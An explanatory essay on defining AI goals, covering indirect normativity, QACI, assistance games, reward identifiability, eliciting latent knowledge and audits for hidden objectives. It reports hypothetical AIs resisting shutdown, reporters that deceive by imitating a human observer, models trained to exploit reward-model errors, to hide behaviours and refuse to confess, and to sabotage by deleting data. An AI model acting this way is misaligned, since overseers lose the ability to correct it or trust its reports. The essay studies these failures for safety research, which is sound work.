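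The effect of a reward error on training also can't always be predicted from its size. Policy-gradient methods gradually adjust a system towards outputs that earn more reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a system trained this way may move towards mediocre outputs and stay there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that ranks every output correctly can therefore slow learning, and some errors in the reward are harmless or even helpful.

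Also, not every misaligned system is a threat to humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned by a strict definition, but it would not necessarily take power away from people. It would do so only if it could gain enough of what it overvalues to outweigh the harm of disempowering them. Suppose its utility function adds 0.01 points for each extra cup of green tea and subtracts 1,000 for human disempowerment. If the bonus has no limit, the system would accept disempowerment in exchange for more than 100,000 extra cups. If the designer caps the total bonus at 1 point, it would never make that trade, and at worst people would drink more green tea than they would like.

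## Defining the goal by reference to people's own judgment

A designer who tries to list everything people value can leave something out or get the trade-offs wrong. The designer can instead define the goal as whatever certain people would conclude if they thought about it under good conditions, and leave the system to work out what they would conclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, and the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying values directly.

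Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w along these lines:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection

With a definition like this, nobody has to foresee the dishwater, the reheated dregs or the broken laptop, because Alice would judge each of them correctly if she considered it. The right-hand side is still in English, but if somebody could replace it with mathematics, the function would be fully formal even though nobody had described what is good.

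A goal can be defined exactly even if nobody can calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares a goal defined by reference to people's judgment to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. We still know, for instance, that this number is less than half of 2^(2^100), because 2 is the only even prime. Similarly, a system might infer a good deal about a utility function that it could never calculate.

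### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known goal of this kind comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

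The wording settles some questions. Alice, who is trying to give up smoking, wishes she were a person who didn't want cigarettes, so the definition favours her considered view over her craving. It leaves many other questions open, such as how much more people should know and how much agreement counts as convergence. It describes what a designer should aim for, but somebody would still have to turn it into a function.

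### Christiano's formalization

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a definition exact enough for a computer to execute, given an absurd amount of time. His forum post *Formalizing value extrapolation* and the discussion below it explain the main steps:

1. Collect detailed brain-scan data from one person. Define H as the mathematical model of a brain that a search through all possible models would select as the explanation of the data.
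2. Define T, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and speed. A Turing machine would do, or an exact specification of the programming language Python with no memory limit.
3. Let H send commands to T and receive the results, so that the modelled person can spend as long as they like working out what they value.
4. Define U as whatever the person finally returns.

In the simplest version, the person returns a utility function, by which Christiano had in mind a single number that the AI tries to make as high as possible. The person can use T to simulate the AI and choose the number based on what it does. For example, they could reward the AI for replacing itself with a better-designed system.

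The AI only needs to form beliefs about how this process would turn out, so nobody has to run it. People can already guess that U would rank torture very low, so an AI that reasons as well as they do could reach the same conclusion and avoid torture long before it knew U in any detail.

One commenter challenged this step by replacing the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the scans but that nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition now begins with a search for the data that match the hash. It still picks out the same person and the same U, and we can still be confident that U condemns torture because we know whose brain we scanned. But an AI with limited computing power that had only the formula could learn nothing about the person from it, so the formula would give the AI no guidance even though it defines U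 correctly.

Christiano answered that the AI could use the knowledge people have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that this would work, since nobody knows how to formalize the questions.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not claim that it was an adequate solution. He later revised it because an AI might be able to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and because hypothetical people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. His newer version relies on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection and judge their own future.

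### Locating a question and an answer

Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, avoid modelling a brain. Their proposal, QACI, short for "question–answer counterfactual interval", starts from two pieces of data. Somebody stores a long string of bits on a computer, called the question, and a person later stores another string, called the answer. The definition then asks what answer the person would have stored if the question had been different. In outline:

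1. Treat each possible universe as a run of a universal quantum Turing machine, and give every possible starting state a weight.
2. Identify our own universe by two enormous files, one that people produce before the question and one that they produce after it but before they launch the AI. The files might include the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.
3. Find the question in the state of the universe.
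4. Replace it with a new question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.
5. Follow the altered universe forward until it contains an answer. A genuine answer carries a signature, a long string that the AI cannot feasibly compute.
6. Read the answer as a mathematical expression that gives a score to each action the AI could take. Combine the scores from all the candidate universes according to their weights.

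The AI then takes the action that it guesses will score highest.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on a pair of programs. The first splits the state of the universe into the question and everything else, and the second puts them back together. Suppose the universe is the string 0010110 and the question is 101. The first program takes out the third, fourth and fifth bits and keeps the rest. If we give the second program 011 instead, it returns 0001110, a universe that differs only in the question. A real stored bit is a pattern of charge in a memory chip, so the programs would have to work on the universe's physical state. Many pairs could do this, and the definition gives more weight to those that are simple and fast and that produce altered universes with nearly the same past as ours.

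The person doesn't have to settle all of ethics in one sitting. Because her answer is an expression, it can apply the same procedure to a new question, so she could pass her notes to another copy of herself or to a team.

The result scores actions, while a utility function scores outcomes. Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function instead but saw no benefit in it. Scoring actions may also suit a weaker system, which could do well by printing useful advice.

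### Whether a formal goal keeps its meaning

The researchers at Orthogonal argue that a goal of this kind avoids the diamond maker's problem, which arose because its goal was stated in concepts that the system later replaced. A mathematical expression does not depend on such concepts. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million whether matter consists of atoms, fields or something else. As the AI becomes more capable, it gets better at estimating the value of the expression, but the value stays the same.

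The Orthogonal researchers therefore look for an expression that would lead to good actions if a computer with unlimited power maximized it. Designers would then have to build a limited system that approximates this maximization well enough, which is a separate, unsolved problem. QACI refers to the physical world, but only to find stored data, which the researchers think is much easier to define robustly than diamonds or strawberries.

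*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) defends the approach against the objection that nobody could compute such a goal. A sufficiently capable AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of learning about the world. The goal only needs to point to those values, and the AI can identify them more easily than by running the definition.

This argument is right that the meaning of the expression stays fixed. But if the expression points to the wrong thing, that error stays fixed too, and a more capable system will pursue the wrong thing more effectively. *The formal goal is a pointer* accepts that if the designers failed to point to their values, the AI would notice and maximize something else.

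The argument also concerns the limit of unlimited computing power, but a real system would act on guesses for some time before reaching that limit. One commenter on the post asked how to prevent a catastrophic mistake during that period, when the AI is confident enough to act but doesn't yet fully understand its goal. The reply suggested adapting a rule against doing harm, but somebody would still have to work out how to do that for QACI.

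### What people still have to judge

Anyone who trusts one of these definitions has to accept that the expression picks out the intended person or data, that the setting doesn't corrupt the person's judgment, and that the person's conclusions should determine the goal. These are all adequacy claims, and formalizing them would restart the regress.

The most technical of these questions is whether the expression picks out the right thing. For Christiano's definition, researchers could compare the model's answers with the real person's, at least over short periods. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that decisions about the model would also be hidden decisions about ethics. For example, hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but knowing what it is like to be hungry may be part of why people care about others.

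QACI's expression might locate the question in the wrong place. Someone elsewhere in the space of possible universes could copy the files and the question to supply their own answer. To prevent this, Leake and Persson favour the states closest in time in which the two programs work. They also leave some parts as requirements that nobody has yet met. For instance, the function that generates signatures must be feasible for people to compute but infeasible for the AI, however clever it is. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary ones. Specialists can check the definition for mistakes and try it on tiny simulated universes, but nobody can run it on the real universe to see what it returns.

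One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined being shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, and thought a person might become resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that somebody with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making a very pleasant environment and a community to work with. Others answered that unlimited power could tempt the person into endless pleasure or procrastination, and that it is too hard for one person to organize a community of simulated people without letting their values drift.

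Christiano also worried that the person would soon realize their situation was hypothetical and change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter, as he thought he would in their place. A person who came to care mainly about the simulated community might direct the AI to serve it instead of us. QACI reduces this risk because the person sits in an ordinary room in an almost unaltered world. The risk may remain, though, because if the original question was a meaningless string of bits, the person can infer from a readable one that they are in the altered world.

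A person using T might start a program that never stops, which would leave U undefined. Stopping every program after a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted to allow computations of any length, so he could not fully rule it out.

Even if the definition finds the right person and the setting does her no harm, her conclusions might lack authority over other people, or even over her present self. *On the limits of idealized values* doubts that idealized attitudes can provide an authoritative standard of value, partly because they may be indeterminate. Alice might reach one view of a good life after a year in a monastery and another after a year of argument with philosophers. If both are reasonable ways to idealize her, whoever chooses between them helps to choose the result. *On the limits of idealized values* suggests that we can decide how much authority to give each process,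 which means that the definition cannot settle the question for us.

In the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, one reader asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder convicted of fraud, had the right values and merely made mistakes. The post's author was 60 percent confident that both men and nearly everyone else would converge on almost the same values if they were rational enough. The commenter would not have trusted even their own reflection on their values, because a person may have different values in a normal society than when holding "keys-to-the-universe". They preferred to point the AI to a social process that most people could justifiably trust.

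The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows enough about philosophical reasoning to specify an idealized version of it. People know that brains can do philosophy and that philosophy seems to make progress, but they find this progress hard to define or even recognize. Scientists can settle disagreements with experiments, and mathematicians with proofs. Dai argues that without such checks, people's views tend to move apart, as they do in politics and religion. He thought that understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to implement something like coherent extrapolated volition would probably take decades, even after someone found a promising approach.

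Designers might leave this problem to the people inside the definition. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* praises Christiano's design for assuming less about the nature of ethics than a rival proposal. But the starting conditions must be good enough for people to notice and correct their mistakes, and Dai argues that we don't know what those conditions are. We do know that sleep, time, accurate information and honest critics help people think, and that flattery and fear do not. Such conditions are probably enough for everyday questions, such as whether a given drink is an acceptable substitute for coffee. They have not been enough to make philosophers agree on questions such as how to weigh the interests of people who don't yet exist.

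The indirect definition would be far too much trouble for a robot that can only press a button and carry a cup. For a system that could change most of the world, though, it probably requires easier judgments than a direct description of the good. A direct function must give reasonable scores to a vast number of outcomes that nobody has imagined, whereas people can state the claims behind QACI in advance and argue about them one at a time, much as logicians argue about the postulates behind Church's thesis.

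But logicians had generations of actual calculations to compare their postulates with. Nobody has watched a person reflect for a thousand years with an unlimited computer, so there is far less evidence about where such reflection leads. Picking out the wrong person may also be a broader mistake than giving the wrong score to tea, because it could make the function wrong about almost everything.

### Assistance games

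Another approach relies on a real person who is present while the system works. In an assistance game, the system tries to maximize a person's utility function without knowing what it is, and has to learn about it from what the person does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his group, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, developed this idea. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares the system's goal to maximizing whatever is written in a sealed envelope. A babysitting robot that always takes the children to the park on Saturdays would do so even if the park were on fire. A robot whose goal is to satisfy the mother can infer from her blocking the door and shouting that she wants the children to stay at home.

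Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the coffee robot is thinking of replacing Alice's old coffee machine. It believes there is a 60 percent chance that she would like this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that she is attached to the old machine, in which case the change would be worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. It has three options:

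| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Replace the machine | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the plan and let Alice stop it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Letting Alice decide is best because she stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would be bad for her. This is an assumption about how her behaviour relates to her utility. If she is half asleep and agrees to everything, announcing the plan is worth −2, the same as going ahead without asking. The theorem that the robot should defer is correct, but somebody has to judge whether the assumption is true of Alice. So the link between behaviour and utility is an adequacy claim. (Researchers who infer values from behaviour have to assume some such link as well.)

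A mistake in the link can make the robot confident of something false. Suppose it assumes that Alice chooses what she prefers nine times out of ten. It starts with two equally likely theories, that she wants plenty of coffee or that she wants to cut down. She wants to cut down, but she accepts ten cups out of habit. When the robot brings another, she reaches for the off switch. Each accepted cup multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and reaching for the switch divides them by 9. The odds that she wants plenty of coffee are now 9⁹ (about 387 million) to one, so the robot concludes that she reached for the switch by mistake.

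The robot also loses its reason to defer to Alice. If serving another cup is worth 10 and the robot expects Alice to stop it by mistake one time in ten, letting her decide is worth only 9.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system defers while it expects to learn something from people, but once it has learned all it can, it acts on its conclusions, whether or not they are right. It may not even defer until then. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer runs for the off switch. If the AI could only guess among its remaining theories or let people switch it off, being switched off might be the better choice, because people would then pursue what they really want. But the AI prefers a third option, which is to resist, find out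 which of its theories fits best, and then make that product. None of its theories is close to what people want, so learning more doesn't make the AI any more useful to them.

Russell objected that the example depends on an unreasonable starting point, because the AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people actually want. With a broader set of theories, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the designers left out the true utility function but included one that would give people 99.9 percent as much utility when maximized, people would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

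Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops learning. It stops when it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further information, and it can foresee this and protect itself from being switched off in the meantime. He also believed that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on values far from human values.

Russell's 99.9 percent refers to results. A learned function can be right about nearly every outcome and still produce results far below that figure, as in the railway example. His reassurance therefore depends on what kind of errors remain after learning.

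They disagreed less about whether learning people's values is easier than writing them down. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is real progress, even though it moves the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anyone knows the right rule. A mathematician can prove that a square-root algorithm is correct because squaring its answer must give back the original number, but nobody has a comparable test for what a system has learned about Alice.

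## Learning a utility function from data and decoding it afterwards

Developers can also use a training process to produce the function. They collect people's scores for various outcomes, or records of what people chose, and adjust a neural network until its scores fit the data. Nobody has to think of the dishwater in advance, because somebody can give it a low score when it turns up among the examples. But developers don't choose what the quantities inside the network mean, so anyone who wants to know what the network rewards has to decode it, which means working out after training what a learned function, or some part of it, stands for.

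This suggests that learning widens the gap between formula and intent, because a designer who trains a function ends up with millions of numbers and has to work out what they mean, while one who writes it starts with a meaning and looks for symbols to express it. Whether learning is worse overall depends on which judgments each method requires and how well people can make them.

### Two routes to a utility function

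Suppose two designers each want a utility function for the coffee robot. The first writes the formula about 200 ml of liquid above 60 °C. She knows the temperature condition is there because Alice likes her coffee hot, but she still has to judge whether the whole formula ranks outcomes as Alice does.

The second designer shows Alice 5,000 photographs of possible outcomes, asks her to score each from 0 to 10, and trains a network to predict the scores. A colleague then studies the network and reports that it gives high scores to brewed coffee within Alice's reach. To trust the robot on the strength of this report, they have to make four judgments:

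1. Alice's scores express what she wants.
2. The network also gives suitable scores to outcomes that were not among the photographs.
3. The colleague has decoded the network correctly.
4. The colleague's description stays true in situations unlike those the colleague studied.

Any of these can be wrong. Alice may have given high scores to attractive mugs. If the photographs show coffee only in white cups, the network may score every white cup highly, however carefully she scored them. The colleague may have tested the network on coffee, milk and water but not gravy, and mistaken a response to brown liquid for a response to coffee. Or the description may be accurate in the kitchen but not in the garden at dusk, where the network responds to shadows.

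The first designer faces some of the same problems. Her idea of what Alice wants can be wrong, as Alice's scores can, and her formula has to cover outcomes she never pictured. But she has nothing to decode as long as the formula refers only to quantities she defined herself. If it refers to a variable in the robot's learned model of the world, as a diamond maker's function might, somebody has to decode that variable too. People can also know what each term is for and still miss what the terms imply together, as expert reviewers did when they approved a specification that an empty list always satisfied.

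If the second designer skipped the decoding and just tested the network on a thousand new photographs, those would probably come from the same kitchens as the first 5,000, so the results would be weak evidence about how it scores photographs taken elsewhere. People decode a network in the hope of getting better evidence. If they know that it responds to coffee, they have some reason to expect sensible scores in the garden too.

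### What the data can single out

A utility function is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would distinguish it from all other candidates. Most research on identifiability concerns reward functions, which score each step of a task, but the problem is the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well.

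*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states the problem formally. Let R* be the person's true reward function, and let f map each reward function to the behaviour of a person who has it. The learner observes f(R*), and a reasonable learner settles on some function R′ that would produce the same behaviour, so that f(R′) = f(R*). Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are therefore indistinguishable to the learner exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The data can reveal which group of functions with the same behaviour contains R*, but not which member of that group is R*.

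*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the utility functions that fit the data may all lead to the same outcome in a given application. The ambiguity is harmless for a task if no change to the function that preserves the data affects which actions are best.

If we only see the walker with the umbrella choose between sure outcomes, her utilities could be 10, 5 and 0 or 8, 4 and 2. A robot that only has to pick sure outcomes for her can use either set, but the two sets sometimes lead to opposite choices when rain is uncertain.

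Better data would help. If we watch her decide on days with many different chances of rain, we can see whether she starts taking the umbrella at one half or at two thirds. The remaining candidate functions, such as the one that assigns utilities of 20, 10 and 0, imply the same choices as the true function in every case.

All this assumes that we know f. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(U/τ), where τ measures how noisy their choices are. If Alice picks coffee over tea 73 percent of the time, then U(coffee) − U(tea) = τ × ln(0.73/0.27), which is about τ. But perhaps she likes both equally and picks coffee more often because it is at the front of the cupboard. If we used that rule for f instead, the same choices would imply a difference of zero.

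### Inferring values without knowing how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know this rule, which they call a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), which specifies an action for every situation. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. To find out what someone values, the learner has to split the policy it observes into a planner and a reward function.

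If the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, it can predict what the person would do in any situation and has nothing more to learn from watching. Even then, it cannot rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, namely one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

We can see the problem in a choice between two drinks:

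| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Coffee |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always picks coffee | Coffee |

A robot that accepts the first explanation will bring Alice coffee, one that accepts the second will bring her tea, and one that accepts the third will have no reason to bring either.

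Watching Alice in more situations wouldn't settle which explanation is right. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) in every situation. Asking Alice wouldn't settle it either, because speaking is behaviour too, and an anti-rational Alice who wants tea would say that she wants coffee. Her behaviour is equally consistent with both explanations, and we reject the second as absurd because of what we already believe about people.

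Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. A program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. So no explanation of the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
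2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate explanation. One is the planner that ignores the reward, together with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
3. These degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest.
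4. A program that produces a sensible explanation (p, R) needs only two minus signs to produce (−p, −R), so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be a single character and all its rivals very long, but choosing that language would mean assuming the answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational. This part of the paper is informal,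 but the main problem doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were as simple as any other, its reversal would be about equally simple.

A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that if the robot can't rule out any reward function, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function, whatever it does.

People do manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. An example would be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. That is enough to rule out the anti-rational Alice, and it is about as secure as the judgment that dishwater isn't coffee. It does not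 settle whether her next cigarette expresses a preference or a lapse. (Language models may already have picked up many such assumptions from what people write.)

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against using biology to avoid these assumptions. If evolution shaped people to pursue their goals efficiently with limited brains, we could derive the planner from a theory of efficient brains. But they argue that such a theory seems extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it would wrongly equate people's goals with evolution's.

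The choice of explanation also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose the robot can give Alice a drug that makes her ask for dishwater. One explanation is that she remains rational and now values dishwater, so a robot that brings it serves her well. Another is that her values haven't changed and the robot has overridden them. Both explanations fit her behaviour before and after the drug, but only the first gives the robot a reason to administer it, because dishwater is cheaper than coffee.

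Looking inside a person's head might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that his hand is better. If we could read the program in her head, we might find that it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. That would suggest that she wants the money. But we would have to decode the number to know that it was her estimate of her chance of winning.

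### Eliciting latent knowledge

A trained model may use information that it never displays. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report such information. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a proposed plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

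Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple plans, where they are sure of the right answers.

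They describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

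| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the video shows it | Yes | In the room | In the room |
| A clumsy thief takes it and the video shows an empty pedestal | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A plan replaces it with a perfect fake | No | Gone | In the room |

Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so the data cannot determine which one training produces. If the people who supplied the answers made mistakes, the human simulator would fit better, because it would reproduce the mistakes.

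Christiano and colleagues try to fix this with better data, and look for a counterexample to each attempt. One person could secretly tamper with the vault and then record what really happened, which would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would pass this test, and would still fail when the AI used physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training them might take far more computing power than training the predictor, so the predictor could still use physics that the assistants can't teach. People could also adopt the most accurate predictive model available, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and people would then no longer know how to answer the question.

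The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, later invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator uses little of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human observer would consider possible.

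These counterexamples show only that training could produce a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that works in the worst case, because a method that relies on people spotting deception may fail once AI systems are more capable than people. They were hopeful about finding one, and thought that honest answers to simple questions about the world might then be enough to define an acceptable utility function, even for a very powerful AI.

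Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of the argument formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, so it makes sense to reward true answers. But if the people or programs evaluating its answers make mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every AI that maximizes its reward will reproduce those mistakes and so be dishonest.

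Their main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and gets every label right. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training process does not favor one model over another when they perform equally well, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's labels.

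The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training processes favour some solutions over others, but whether they favour honest ones is an empirical question. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal workings as well as its answers. The real problem may be harder in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

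*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labeling training examples by the quality of the evaluation behind them, so that developers can later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. It cites encouraging evidence that models often contain the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns in their internal activity that track truth. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so somebody would have to judge whether the model had correctly extended the pattern from real evaluators to the ideal one.

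### Audits for planted objectives

To test whether people can decode what a model has learned, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one built for this purpose. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people will rate a response and is sometimes wrong. The researchers gave a language model documents describing 52 such errors and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

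Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three of them found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Only those three teams had access to the training data. This is good evidence that people can sometimes decode an objective. But the training data included documents about the errors the model exploited, and developers who worry about an accidental objective will not usually have documents that describe it.

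Human audits are also hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors vary in skill and can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In an audit of a real model, nobody can be sure that the auditors have found everything. Researchers have since tried to make the tests easier to repeat. For example, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the audited model for others to study.

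Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained four versions of a language model to show each one, for 56 models in all. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

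Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested what happened when they gave it one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
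| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts. Without the helper, these tools made almost no difference.

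Tools for inspecting the network's internals were less effective. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind of model.

Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. The investigator might hardly use the tool, lose the evidence among irrelevant results, or not see what the evidence implied. For example, a sparse autoencoder may list features that are active while a model answers, but somebody still has to work out what those features have in common and whether it matters.

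These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Without extra tools, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the scoring was generous, because a grader who knew the answer picked the right guess out of ten. In a real audit, somebody would have to pick without knowing the answer.

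A hidden behaviour is also much simpler than a utility function. An investigator who correctly reports that a model flatters its users has found one behaviour. To support an adequacy claim, people would need to know how the model ranks a vast number of outcomes, including how it weighs flattery against everything else.

A description can also be right about the situations an auditor has studied and wrong about others. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used them in another blind audit. The models did this during the company's internal work but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who studied only their ordinary conversations might describe those accurately and miss the sabotage.

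### Values that people cannot write down

Even if decoding is difficult, people may have no better option than learning. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that people could not write rules that adequately describe their values, so AI systems should learn those values statistically.

He contrasts a self-driving car with the AI of an imagined company called Omniscience. The car's model of the street is simpler than its designers' own, so they can specify how it should respond to cyclists and pedestrians. Omniscience's AI talks with everybody every day and builds a model of society that no person could understand. The head of the company cannot write detailed safeguards into such a model, so he tells the AI to maximize profits. A human manager would assume that this excludes killing and stealing, but the AI would not.

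Hibbard's argument is strong where it concerns stating values. Alice can reject the dishwater at a glance, but the coffee robot's designer had to keep repairing the formula. Learning a utility function from data can make use of people's ability to recognize what they want without requiring them to define it.

But the Omniscience example also shows how hard decoding could be, because people who can't understand the AI's model of society can't easily check what a learned function of that model rewards. An AI that learns people's values may also have a reason to change them to ones that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes to prevent this by scoring outcomes at one time according to the values people hold at another. For example, the AI could not raise its score for next year by changing what people will want next year. Somebody would then have to decide which time to use and how to treat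 changes of mind that people would welcome.

A designer can define the goal in terms of what people would conclude on reflection, instead of writing rules or training a network on examples. In narrow tasks, rules may be good enough.

### When two minds' concepts can be translated

Decoding would be easier if AI systems and people tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions under which one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. They consider two minds that make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a mind infers rather than observes directly.

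Suppose somebody fills a jug with either coffee or tea and takes one spoonful from the top and another from the bottom. Alice explains what she tastes with a latent variable, the kind of drink. It meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the kind of drink, tasting one spoonful gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either spoonful alone is enough to tell what kind of drink it is.

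Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Now suppose a robot uses some other variable M, which may be very complicated but meets the mediation condition. Then M determines the kind of drink:

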